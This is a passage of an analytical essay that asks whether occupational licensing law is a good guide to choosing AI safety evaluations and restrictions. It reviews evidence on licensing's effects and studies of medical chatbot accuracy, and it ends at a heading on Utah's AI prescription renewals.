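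The link with danger has also changed over time. Attorneys, pharmacists and physicians were among the first to need licences. Between 1900 and 1950, states began regulating occupations that were less and less risky, and by the end of that period the new additions, including hairdressers and manicurists, were no riskier than the typical job. The trend then reversed, and the average risk of newly regulated occupations had levelled off by the 1980s. But states permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the rules in the data, and many of the repeals, such as those for horseshoers and watchmakers, came after the trade had nearly disappeared.

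Political organisation mattered as well. Carollo and colleagues found the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including medicine, pharmacy, law and civil engineering. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation was about 20 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The chance had not been rising unusually beforehand, which supports the view that the associations caused the increase. The effect was among the largest for pharmacists. There was no effect for civil engineers, perhaps because their national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat several bills.

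Every state now licenses all nine of these occupations, so the associations affected when states passed the laws, and the study can't show that they got harmless work licensed. Comparing the 20 points with the seven for criticality therefore doesn't show that lobbying matters three times as much as danger. Pharmacy is both dangerous and well organised. The paper ends with a 1952 anecdote, possibly apocryphal, in which a trade's representatives tell a governor they are interested in "a little of each" when asked whether they want to protect the public or create a monopoly.

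### How much the lines vary

Places with similar work license different people, so danger alone does not decide who needs a licence. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) compared 44 countries using new and existing nationally representative surveys. About 14 percent of workers in Denmark held a licence that their job required, against more than 40 percent in India and South Africa. The typical figure was about 25 percent. Countries with more licensing tended to be poorer and to score worse on measures such as the rule of law and control of corruption.

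India's 42.5 percent is the least certain of these figures. Marginal Revolution's *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026), a post on an economics blog, points out that the analysis drops anyone who says their job requires a licence they don't have. In India that may describe many people working illegally, and including them would raise the figure. On the other hand, where few people get a licence, workers may report that it isn't really required. Hartley and Kleiner warn that their surveys rely on self-reports and focus on the formal sector.

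The post goes too far in concluding that licensing can't exist for safety or quality because well-run countries such as Denmark do so little of it. A government can also control danger by inspecting workplaces or making employers liable, and Hartley and Kleiner note that Germany, Australia and Israel are rich, well governed and heavily licensed. The surveys count workers, not occupations, so they can't show whether the jobs Denmark leaves unlicensed are the harmless ones or the dangerous ones. They do show that a list of occupations based on India's licensing rules would cover about three times as large a share of workers as a list based on Denmark's.

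American states also differ in which occupations they license. *2026 State Occupational Licensing Index* (Timmons, Trudeau and Seevers, 2026) covers 246 occupations in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. By a count of its table, only 50 of the occupations have their own licence in all 51 jurisdictions. The index also counts occupations whose work is reserved under some other licence. Alabama has no acupuncturist's licence, for example, but only physicians may practise acupuncture there. On this broader count, which suits the licence map better, Oregon restricts 180 of the occupations and Missouri 123.

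Even when states agree that a job needs a licence, they may require different amounts of training. Furman (2016), who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Senate that Michigan required three years of education and training for a licensed security guard, while most other states required 11 days or less. The Institute for Justice's *Questionable Burdens* reports that Rhode Island requires commercial heating and air-conditioning contractors to work under a licensed contractor for eight years, while five states require no education or experience.

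Length of training is also a poor measure of danger when comparing different jobs. The same source reports an average requirement of 342 days for a cosmetologist and 36 for an entry-level emergency medical technician. The institute, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, infers that cosmetologists are overregulated. They may be, though some jobs take longer to learn. Either way, ranking AI uses by length of training would put cosmetology well above emergency medical care.

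### Officials usually advise against new licences

Some states require a "sunrise" review, in which officials assess a proposed licence before the legislature votes on it. Reviewers typically look for evidence of harm and ask whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. *Too Many Licenses?* (Sanchez, Pohl and Knepper, 2022) covers 494 of these reviews, conducted in 15 states between 1985 and 2017 and involving 208 occupations. Occupational and professional associations started at least 83 percent of them and consumer advocates started 4 percent, much as Friedman would have expected.

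About 80 percent of the reviews did not recommend a licence, and 54 percent recommended no new regulation of any kind. Even for health occupations, 75 percent of reviews did not recommend a licence. Legislatures still enacted 84 of the 273 licences that reviewers had not recommended, on average eight years after the review.

The Institute for Justice published this study too, but the recommendations came from state officials. A bigger limitation is that the reviews cover only new proposals, so the 80 percent leaves out occupations such as surgery that were already licensed by 1985. Advice against a licence also doesn't always mean the work is harmless. West Virginia's legislative auditor opposed a separate licence for marriage and family therapists because the state already regulated them as counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

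The quality of the reviews varies widely. The Institute for Justice's *Is Licensing a Good Idea?* reports that Colorado's reviewers recommended a new licence in 8 percent of cases and Arizona's in 61 percent. Colorado law gives each review at least ten months, while Arizona's legislative committees finish theirs in one or a few meetings and rarely, if ever, do their own research.

When Colorado considered whether to regulate dialysis technicians in 2006, its reviewer interviewed patients and technicians, visited clinics, and asked two state agencies what complaints they had received. Someone deciding whether to test an AI system on dialysis questions would learn far more from those findings than from the fact that 11 jurisdictions license the technicians. Sunrise reports like this one may well be the most useful material an evaluator can get from licensing law, even when they recommend against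 a licence.

### The licence as a classifier

We can measure the mismatch by treating the licence as a test for danger and calculating its precision and recall. Precision is the share of licensed occupations that are dangerous. When it is low, the map has many false alarms. Recall is the share of dangerous occupations that are licensed. When it is low, the map has many missed domains, meaning dangerous uses that it leaves out.

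The licence counts in the table below come from Timmons and colleagues. The danger ratings are illustrative, and a reader could reasonably change some of them. "High" means an ordinary mistake could plausibly kill or seriously injure someone other than the worker.

| Occupation | Jurisdictions that reserve the work (of 51) | Danger to others (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 51 | High |
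| Pharmacist | 51 | High |
| Professional engineer | 51 | High |
| Barber | 51 | Low |
| Landscape architect | 51 | Low |
| Auctioneer | 22 | Low |
| Perfusionist | 18 | High |
| Dialysis technician | 11 | High |
| Crane operator | 11 | High |
| Interior designer | 3 | Low |
| Diving instructor | Not in the index | High |

If a licence anywhere is enough, ten of the eleven occupations count as licensed. The exception is the diving instructor, whose legal status varies from country to country. Six of those ten licensed occupations are dangerous, so precision is 6/10, or 60 percent. Six of the seven dangerous occupations in the table are licensed, so recall is 6/7, or 86 percent.

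That is less impressive than it looks, because a job counts as licensed if even one state licenses it. With enough legislatures, nearly any job will be licensed somewhere. The Institute for Justice's *Results* shows that one state licenses florists and two others license plant nursery workers.

### Counting only near-universal licences

An obvious fix is to count only the occupations that almost every jurisdiction licenses. The Institute for Justice's *Do Licensing's Burdens Make Sense?* argues that states would agree about a licence more often if it were truly necessary, so a licence found in only a few states is suspect. Carollo and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that states regulate riskier occupations more widely.

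In the table, the repair leaves five licensed occupations: the physician, the pharmacist, the engineer, the barber and the landscape architect. Three of the five are dangerous, so precision is still 60 percent. But only three of the seven dangerous occupations are now licensed, so recall falls from 86 percent to 43 percent. The repair removed the auctioneer and the interior designer, but it also removed three dangerous occupations: the perfusionist, the dialysis technician and the crane operator.

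The figures depend heavily on the choice of occupations and the ratings. For example, landscape architects design retaining walls and drainage, and rating them as dangerous would raise the repaired precision to 80 percent. The fall in recall is more reliable, because making a rule stricter can never increase the number of dangerous occupations it catches. The dangerous occupations lost here are ones in which a mistake can kill someone within minutes.

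Precision is easier to check on the full list of 50 occupations that have their own licence everywhere. By a rough count, 26 treat or care for patients. Adding engineers, architects, nursing home administrators and two grades of wastewater operator makes 31, or 62 percent, that could plausibly cause serious physical harm. If serious harm also includes losing one's savings or liberty, the total rises to 40 with accountants, attorneys, court interpreters and six occupations in property, insurance and investment. Six of the remaining ten involve hair, skin or nails.

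The near-universal list is a fairly good place to start choosing evaluations, provided that nobody treats it as complete. The looser list is probably better for this purpose, because an evaluator can quickly strike out a few false alarms, such as manicurists, but a missing domain may go unnoticed. The near-universal list is less suitable for deciding restrictions, because it still includes barbers even though the rule was tightened to remove false alarms.

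States may have seen little need to license the missing occupations because other safeguards were already in place. Perfusionists and dialysis technicians work in hospitals and clinics, where doctors supervise them and the institution is responsible for their mistakes. Federal rules require most crane operators on construction sites to be certified, whether or not the state requires a licence. These safeguards don't extend to chatbots. For example, when someone on home dialysis asks a chatbot about a machine alarm, no charge nurse is there to check the answer.

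Agreement among 51 jurisdictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because states copy each other. Carollo and colleagues estimate that between 1870 and 1940, a state whose neighbours all regulated an occupation was more than twice as likely as the average state to regulate it in a given year. The effect was smaller after 1980 but still large. Some unanimous results come from a single federal decision. They note that the federal government in effect required states to license nursing assistants, real estate appraisers and mortgage loan originators, all of which are on the list of 50.

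The list also depends on who compiles it. The Institute for Justice found that every jurisdiction licenses truck drivers and pest control applicators, but neither occupation is among the 246 in the index. The institute counted 48 jurisdictions that license residential landscape contractors, while Timmons and colleagues counted 21 that license landscaping contractors. Different definitions of a licence probably explain some of the gap. An evaluator who used either list without checking it would be relying on its compilers' definitions as well as the legislatures' choices.

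New kinds of work would be the slowest to qualify. Occupations first regulated after 1950 took an average of about 17 years to become regulated in 25 states, even counting only those that at least half the states eventually regulated. A near-universal rule would exclude a dangerous new occupation for at least that long.

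## Does licensing make services safer?

Economists have mostly not found that licensing makes services better or safer, but they have rarely studied its effect in the most dangerous professions. A licensing law can protect customers even if the trade lobbied for it, so why legislatures passed it is a separate question. Whether licensing improves services matters for AI mainly because anyone who requires a licensed professional to check a model's output is assuming that the licence makes the checking better.

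### The case against licensing

Nearly all the studies reviewed in Johnson's *Occupational Licensing in the United States* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026) conclude that licensing requirements have "little to no effect on (measured) quality". The effect on pay is much clearer. She cites one estimate that fully licensing an occupation raises its wages by 15 percent.

The Obama administration came to a similar view in a 2015 report. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Occupational Licenses Keep Consumers Safer?* (2015), only two of the 12 studies of quality found that stricter licensing improved it, while nine of the 11 studies of prices found that it raised them significantly. Furman, whose council helped write the report, told the Senate that most of the evidence does not show that stricter requirements improve quality, public safety or health.

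There are good theoretical reasons why a licence might not help. According to a brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, exams and training should keep out some bad practitioners and improve the rest, but a licence also limits competition, which gives practitioners less reason to do good work. Higher prices may also lead some customers to go without. The best-known example is a 1981 study of electricians by Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston, which critics of licensing still cite (e.g. Yelvington, 2015, *Why the White House is opening up about occupational licensing*). States with stricter licensing had fewer electricians per person and more accidental electrocutions, perhaps because more householders did their own wiring. This is only a correlation, but it shows how licensing could make the public less safe even if every licensed electrician were excellent.

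Dentistry provides some of the critics' best medical evidence. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) used dental examinations of new Air Force recruits from across the country to compare oral health with how hard it was to become a dentist in each state. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's summary (2020), stricter licensing raised the price of dental work but did not improve oral health. A strength of the study is that it measured the condition of people's teeth, not their opinion of the dentist. But recruits are mostly young and healthy, and examining their teeth can't detect deaths under anaesthetic.

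Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues studied a large online platform where people hire painters, plumbers and other home improvement workers. Customers cared a lot about reviews and very little about whether the platform had verified a worker's licence. The Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings* describes a separate survey in which 13 percent of customers mentioned reviews among their reasons for choosing someone, and less than 1 percent mentioned licensing. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with higher prices and less competition, but not with more satisfied customers. I would not read too much into the survey, because some customers may have assumed that everyone on the platform was licensed. Customer satisfaction may also miss safety problems, because a customer can easily judge whether a new socket is straight but not whether it will start a fire in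 ten years.

The Institute for Justice's *Raising Barriers Not Quality* (2022) compared the Yelp ratings of businesses on either side of state borders, where customers are similar but licensing rules differ. Eight of its nine comparisons showed no significant difference in quality. In the ninth, unlicensed tree trimmers in Virginia were rated higher than licensed ones in Maryland. The current web version, the Institute for Justice's *Discussion*, reports different exceptions, with cosmetologists rated higher in New York than in Connecticut or New Jersey, whose licences are more burdensome. The exceptions evidently depend on how the analysts handle the data, though neither version found that licensing helped. The institute, which campaigns against licensing, also published the studies of florists and tour guides that critics often cite. Even if all of these studies are sound, the florist results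 are weak evidence about safety, because floristry poses little danger to customers.

### Uber drivers in two cities

Uber's dispatch system allows a neater comparison, because it sends the nearest driver whether or not that driver has a licence. In his 2022 dissertation, Jason Hicks studied trips where the two drivers closest to the passenger were one licensed and one unlicensed, so which of them got the job was close to random.

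New Jersey lets drivers with a New York City for-hire licence pick up passengers alongside its own drivers, who don't have one. The New York licence costs at least $2,000 upfront and requires a fingerprint check, a defensive driving course and a 24-hour course on driving for hire. According to the Department of Labor's review of the dissertation *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*, the dissertation used data on about 480,000 trips by licensed drivers and 980,000 by unlicensed ones. The licensed drivers got lower star ratings but braked and accelerated harshly less often.

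The pattern was reversed in Houston, which required drivers to have a fingerprint check and a licence until Texas overrode the rule in May 2017. Drivers licensed before then got higher ratings than those who started later, but they braked harshly more often.

The Department of Labor rated the causal evidence from both cities as low, because the dispatch system makes the passengers comparable but not the drivers. In Houston, the licensed drivers had far more experience than the newcomers. The difference may therefore not come from what the two licences required, though a defensive driving course might well make someone brake more gently, while a fingerprint check wouldn't.

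Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, have since reworked the analysis with additional statistical methods. They found no consistent evidence that licensing improved anything for passengers in either place. In Houston, the newcomers' ratings and driving were indistinguishable from those of the licensed drivers, despite the gap in experience. This is substantial evidence for the critics, although Uber supplied the data and had an interest in lighter rules. The analysis also doesn't test whether fingerprint checks serve their main purpose of keeping violent people from driving passengers, since star ratings and braking data would be poor ways to detect them.

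### Boards that go easy on their members

A defender of licensing might reply that entry requirements matter less than a board's power to take away the licence of someone who hurts people, because that threat should make other licence holders careful.

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues in *The Licensing Racket* (2025) that boards do this badly. She spent years observing licensing boards in Tennessee, where most board members come from the profession they regulate. Freakonomics Radio's *Is Professional Licensing a Racket?* quotes her description of the boards as "a thicket of self-dealing and ineptitude". She says they keep good workers out and let bad ones stay, including doctors who went on practising after prescribing opioids dangerously. The 2015 White House report made a milder criticism. In a passage the Mackinac Center quotes, it gave lax monitoring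 by many boards as one reason licensing fails to improve quality.

Allensworth's evidence that boards let dangerous people keep working weakens one of the better arguments for licensed reviewers of AI output, which is that they have a livelihood to lose. Boards usually act on complaints, and someone harmed by a chatbot's answer may not know that a pharmacist approved it, let alone which one. The evidence comes largely from watching one state's boards, so it doesn't show how often boards elsewhere let dangerous people keep working. It also doesn't show that the entry exams are useless.

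### What happens when supervision is relaxed

Many American states let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training in diagnosis and treatment, practise only under a doctor's oversight. This requirement is the closest human parallel to an AI reviewer rule. Other states have dropped it, so researchers can check whether this harmed patients.

In 2016, Kleiner and three co-authors estimated that tighter rules on nurse practitioners raised the price of well-child visits, which are routine check-ups for healthy children, by 3 to 16 percent. Infant mortality and malpractice premiums did not change. Johnson cites similar findings for other professions. States that let nurse-midwives do more had fewer induced labours and caesarean sections, with no change in infant mortality. Letting psychologists prescribe drugs appears to have reduced suicides, presumably because more people could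 get treatment.

Several states removed a required reviewer, and no measurable outcome got worse. This casts doubt on the assumption that a reviewer rule must make people safer. However, the people released from supervision were trained clinicians with their own licences, and check-ups on healthy children are among the safest kinds of medical care.

In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied a harder setting, emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans and had begun letting nurse practitioners work independently. A patient's chance of seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor depended partly on how many nurse practitioners happened to be on duty, which had little to do with how ill the patient was. Patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed about 11 percent longer and had about 20 percent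 more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days.

These results don't contradict the study of check-ups. A doctor's extra training probably matters much more for a patient with chest pain than for a healthy toddler. Chan and Chen also found that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 percent of the time. A scope-of-practice rule can therefore reflect a real average difference in skill and still be a rather poor guide to how skilled a particular person is.

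### Midwives and maternal deaths

The main evidence that licensing saved lives comes from childbirth in the early twentieth century. Midwives then attended nearly half of American births, and most had little formal training. Only eight states had any licensing requirement for midwives in 1900, and 16 more added one by 1920. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing on Consumer Welfare* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2016) used the different dates and details of these laws to estimate their effect on maternal deaths between 1900 and 1940.

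One study found that licensing midwives cut maternal mortality by 6 to 7 percent. Johnson reports that the version published in 2020 put the estimate at around 8 percent. There is weaker evidence that licensing may also have modestly reduced deaths among nonwhite infants and deaths from diarrhoea among children under two.

The details make it more believable that licensing caused the fall in deaths. NBER's *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality*, a summary of the paper, reports that deaths from puerperal fever fell by almost 7 percent and deaths from other causes by 5 percent. Puerperal fever was then the leading cause of maternal death, and midwives could help prevent it with antiseptic technique. The effect was larger in states where midwives had to pass an exam or graduate from a recognised school. Mississippi, by contrast, judged applicants on character, cleanliness and intelligence.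 The effect was also strongest in cities, where officials seem to have enforced the laws more strictly.

This pattern suggests that licensing helped by making midwives acquire knowledge, so a state might have achieved much the same by running free classes. Teaching a midwife about antiseptics in 1915 is also very different from adding another requirement for a modern nurse. In a passage quoted by the Mackinac Center, Anderson and colleagues called it an open question whether licensing doctors and dentists improves health. Still, even some critics of licensing accept the historical evidence. Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing* quotes Edward Timmons, a co-author of the state licensing index, as granting that early licensing of physicians and midwives brought consumers some benefits.

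### Why most studies could miss a large benefit

The midwife study is unusual because it compares licensed and unlicensed practice, covers a dangerous job, and counts deaths. Most other research lacks at least one of these features.

Many studies compare a strict licence with a looser one. A 2015 policy brief from Brookings, a think tank, points out that licences often differ by degree, both in how much someone must do to get one and in how many tasks are reserved for licence holders. During the 2010s, for example, many states cut the training required of cosmetologists from an average of 1,800 hours to 1,500. If haircuts stayed the same, we would learn that the last 300 hours were probably a waste of time, but almost nothing about the first 300.

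Until 2021, American medical students had to travel to one of five cities and pay for a test of their clinical and communication skills, which over 90 percent of them passed. Johnson thinks abolishing the test probably had no effect on the quality of doctors. She may well be right, but that would not be a reason to think medical school has no effect.

The choice of outcomes is a bigger problem for anyone interested in safety. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists 29 earlier studies of licensing and quality. By a count of its table, five found a positive relationship, three a negative one, 12 no effect and nine mixed results. But 16 of the 29 concern teachers, accountants or people who sell property. Only four measured deaths. Of those, a study of midwives found a positive relationship, one study of physicians found mixed results, and another study of physicians and one of nurse practitioners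 found no effect. The table's only study of airline pilots measured quality by flight delays.

Deaths are hard to use as a measure of safety because they are usually rare. Suppose that unlicensed workers kill one customer in every 100,000 jobs, and that a licence would halve the rate. A study would need about 4.7 million jobs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. There would be about 47 expected deaths in the unlicensed group and 24 in the licensed one. The New Jersey Uber data, though very large for this field, cover about 1.5 million trips in total. Maternal deaths were far more common in the era of the midwife study. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has put the rate at the start of the twentieth century at six to nine per 1,000 live births, which is why the study could detect a reduction of 6 or 7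 percent.

Scores like "two out of 12" can also mislead because they treat all studies that found no significant effect the same way. Some of those studies may have ruled out a large benefit, while others may have been too small to detect one.

Researchers can't compare licensed and unlicensed states for the highest-stakes professions, such as medicine and law, because every state has licensed physicians and lawyers for over a century. Johnson makes this her main caveat. Researchers can study only occupations that some states have never licensed, and these are likely to be the ones where a licence does least. It therefore isn't very surprising that licensing them has little effect.

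The professions' own efforts to standardise make it even harder to find out whether licensing standards work. Cox, in testimony to Wisconsin legislators, defended licensing on behalf of a coalition of professions that have adopted uniform standards of education, examination and experience across the states. Uniform standards are convenient for professionals who move between states, but they also remove the variation that researchers would need to test the standards' effects.

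Research on health regulation outside economics provides little evidence on whether licensing makes services safer. Browne and colleagues began with 3,833 references on the regulation of health and care professionals and narrowed them to the 81 most relevant. Most of these described current practice using fairly weak data, and few could show that regulation had caused anything.

Campaigners tend to leave out these caveats. In *Freeing Workers to Work*, a Cato Institute post, Miron (2026) links to Johnson's review as evidence against the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers, without mentioning that the review's findings can't be generalized to physicians or lawyers. The Institute for Justice is more careful, conceding in *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* that research on health, safety and quality is "comparatively sparse". Furman told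 the Senate that researchers had studied only a handful of specific requirements, and he still thought it reasonable to license pilots and doctors.

Many requirements for low-risk jobs probably do nothing useful, and the same is probably often true of extra requirements on top of an existing licence. We don't seem to know how much safer medical licences make medicine. Most people, including most critics of licensing, would guess that they make surgery much safer, but they would be reasoning from how surgery works rather than from research findings.

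### A useless licence in a dangerous field

All of these studies estimate the difference in harm between work done under strict licensing and work done under loose licensing or none. That difference can be zero at any level of harm, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the work is. Suppose a medical procedure kills 50 patients per million whether or not the practitioner has a licence, while flower arranging kills nobody either way. Licensing has no effect in either case, but treating the two alike when choosing which AI uses to test would be a serious mistake.

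The research therefore has different implications for the two decisions about AI. Anyone who requires a licensed reviewer is claiming that a licensed person would catch errors that would be missed by an experienced reviewer without a licence, or if there were no reviewer. None of the studies above measured how well people check software output, so they can't settle whether this is true. Reviewing is also a different job from practising, and a good diagnostician might be bad at noticing the one wrong sentence in a fluent answer. But researchers have often looked for a benefit from stricter licensing and not found one, so a company or legislature that requires a licence should provide some evidence that it helps.

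On this point, Anthropic's rule looks better than OpenAI's because it is mainly about competence, and the midwife study found the largest benefit in states that tested or taught midwives. OpenAI's requirement of a licensed professional is easier to check, but there is little evidence that the licence itself makes services safer. The emergency department results suggest an exception for urgent and complicated cases, where it may matter a lot whether the reviewer is a doctor or a nurse practitioner.

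Where to run a domain safety evaluation depends on how badly a wrong answer could hurt people and how likely the model is to give one, whether or not licensing works. Taking warfarin with ibuprofen, for example, would still be dangerous if every study of pharmacy licensing found no effect. If anything, ineffective licensing is a reason to test more carefully, because the professional who was supposed to catch the model's mistakes may not catch them.

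## What do medicine and pharmacy show?

Doctors who check chatbots' medical answers find errors that could seriously hurt people, so licensing law is a good basis for including medicine in safety testing. But it is a poor guide to which medical tasks to test, because many of the worst errors are in advice that its lists of reserved acts leave out, such as whether a symptom can wait a few days.

### What people ask chatbots to do

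In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many such questions ask for something close to a reserved act. In Ontario's terms, they might look like this:

| Request to a chatbot | Closest controlled act in Ontario |
|---|---|
| "I have a fever and a stiff neck. What have I got?" | Communicating a diagnosis |
| "Which of these antibiotics should I take?" | Prescribing a drug |
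| "Can I halve my blood pressure tablets?" | Prescribing, since the answer changes a prescribed dose |
| "Is this safe with my other medicines?" | Part of the check a pharmacist makes before dispensing |
| "Can this wait until Monday?" | None |
| "Do stem cells repair knees?" | None |

A chatbot can't hand over tablets, but it can attempt the checking, where much of a pharmacist's skill lies. The question about Monday is not a request for a diagnosis or a drug. The list of acts doesn't cover a bad answer to it, though Ontario's separate ban on risky health advice might. Recommending ordinary ibuprofen, even to someone on warfarin, isn't prescribing either, because anyone can buy ibuprofen.

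### Models pass the exams

Doctors have to pass exams to get a licence, so an obvious way to test a model on licensed work is to give it similar exams. Models do very well on them. *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash* (Meyer, Karay and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in early 2025 on 200 multiple-choice questions from a test that German-speaking medical students take throughout their studies. DeepSeek-R1 got 96 percent right, Gemini 2.0 Flash 94 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini 92.5 percent. Students averaged 35 percent on the same questions, though many of them were years from graduating. The paper also cites a comparison on the US licensing exam, in which DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 percent and OpenAI's o1 95 percent.

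All of these models are now well out of date, and we can't learn much about their successors from exams like this, because the newer models have little room left to improve on them. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the exam. One question described stiff, enlarged finger joints without redness or swelling. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both answered osteoarthritis, which wasn't among the options, and the official answer was rheumatoid arthritis. Enlarged end joints are a textbook sign of osteoarthritis, so a rheumatologist might well agree with the models' answer.

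### Patients do worse with the same models

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested whether this knowledge reaches the public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

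When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The conversation differs from the exam mainly because the patient has to pick out the relevant facts, which an exam question supplies with little else. Patients don't know which details matter, and people in the trial often left important ones out of their first message. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the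 user might not pick it out from the other suggestions.

Exams work better for people than for models because a medical graduate who passes one has also spent years talking to patients under supervision. The graduate's score is therefore evidence of wider skills. A model can get the same score without being able to draw out a symptom that the patient forgot to mention. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than the real people, so a developer who used this cheaper method would probably overestimate its model's safety.

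The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone who is really in pain might give more detail or pay more attention to the answer. Newer models may also ask better questions. But a 2026 study, also in *Nature Medicine*, suggests that patients' omissions aren't the only problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 cases written by clinicians to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in about half of all the emergencies. For example, in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, it advised seeing a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours.

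### Errors of omission

Models also make dangerous mistakes when the user is a doctor. The NOHARM study, which Wu and colleagues released in December 2025, used 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Specialists rated how much thousands of possible actions would help or harm the patient, and the researchers scored 31 models' recommendations against those ratings. The recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, depending on the model.

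About 77 percent of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test that the patient needed. An evaluation that used reserved acts as its list of tasks would naturally check for wrong diagnoses and wrong prescriptions. It could easily miss a model that gives a reasonable diagnosis but doesn't recommend a blood test the patient needs.

The best models in the study scored nearly ten percentage points higher on safety than the generalist doctors who answered the same questions, which weakens the case for having a generalist review the models' answers. Scores on existing knowledge tests had a correlation of only 0.61 to 0.64 with safety. Squaring those correlations shows that knowledge scores account for roughly 40 percent of the variation in safety between models.

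OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test more of what licensing exams leave out. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for scoring the replies. OpenAI's o3 scored 60 percent, against 32 percent for GPT-4o, which was about a year older. On a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, o3 scored 32 percent and GPT-5, released that August, scored 46 percent. Models are improving quickly on a test much closer to real use than a licensing exam, though most of the conversations are synthetic and a model grades the replies.

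HealthBench sorts its conversations into themes that include emergency referrals, seeking missing context and responding under uncertainty. None of these themes corresponds to a reserved act. Models did relatively well at emergency referrals and worse at seeking context, which fits the problems Bean and colleagues saw. Someone designing tests from a practice act would have had no particular reason to test these two skills separately.

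### Everyday questions

Two studies published in 2026 looked at the sort of health questions people ask chatbots without thinking of it as a consultation. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes a February 2025 audit of Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. The researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly steer someone towards an ineffective treatment, or harm someone who followed it without professional guidance. They rated 30 percent of answers somewhat problematic and 20 percent highly problematic.

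The questions were written to push the models towards misinformation, so ordinary users would probably get fewer bad answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Licensed professionals handle vaccination and cancer treatment, while many personal trainers and nutrition coaches need no licence. Possibly the licensed fields have produced clearer guidelines for the models to learn from. If so, using licensing rules to choose what to evaluate would direct evaluators to the topics where models are already most reliable. But a wrong answer about cancer is usually worse than a wrong answer about protein shakes, so a lower error rate doesn't make cancer a lower priority.

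Most of the questions also asked only for general information, so reserved-act rules would have allowed most of the bad answers.

The other study, Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT*, drew on a contest in which 34 staff and students submitted 212 health prompts with the models' replies. Entrants could choose GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 8B, which were old models even when the results came out. Nine doctors judged 76.2 percent of the replies accurate. One prize was for the reply most likely to cause harm, so some entrants were presumably trying to get bad answers.

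Performance was best in obstetrics and gynaecology and in ear, nose and throat medicine, and worst in internal medicine, neurology and dermatology. The study spread only 212 prompts across many specialties, so the ranking could change in a larger study. Even if the ranking were exact, an evaluator couldn't use licensing law to identify the weak fields, because a US medical licence covers all of them. Board certification would be more useful because it is divided by specialty, though it is legally voluntary.

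### The same drug under different rules

Pharmacy shows how much legal scope can vary while the danger stays the same. Oregon began letting pharmacists prescribe hormonal contraception in 2016. Many states have followed, but in others customers still need a doctor or nurse to prescribe the same pill. Ontario began letting pharmacists prescribe for a list of minor ailments only in 2023.

A pharmacist's scope can change suddenly. In late August 2025, the pharmacy chain CVS began requiring a prescription for the updated COVID vaccine in more than a dozen states. Those states' laws tied pharmacists' authority to the recommendations of a federal advisory committee, which had not yet voted. Pharmacists elsewhere could give eligible customers the same vaccine without a prescription.

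States also differ on emergency refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that most US states let a pharmacist refill a long-term medicine when the prescriber can't be reached, though Arizona and Oklahoma allow it only in a declared emergency. A Utah pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth, or the amount last dispensed, if the drug isn't a controlled substance and the patient is currently using it.

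The licence map is still a useful guide to evaluation despite this variation, because legislatures disagree about which professional should prescribe the pill or give the vaccine but nearly all reserve the work for some professional. An evaluator who pooled the scopes of doctors, nurses and pharmacists would get much the same list of tasks in Oregon as in a stricter state. The variation matters for restrictions, because a restriction has to specify which professional must be involved. Under OpenAI's licence clause, for example, an app that recommends a contraceptive pill could rely on a pharmacist in Oregon but might need a doctor or nurse elsewhere.

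Whether a drug needs a prescription is probably a better sign of danger than who may prescribe it. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a norgestrel contraceptive pill for sale without a prescription, after first approving it as a prescription drug in 1973. The company had to provide evidence that ordinary people could tell from the label whether the pill was suitable for them and then use it correctly. The regulator needed to know how customers behaved without a professional present, and checking the label's medical accuracy would not have shown that. Bean and colleagues tested something similar for chatbots.

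### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

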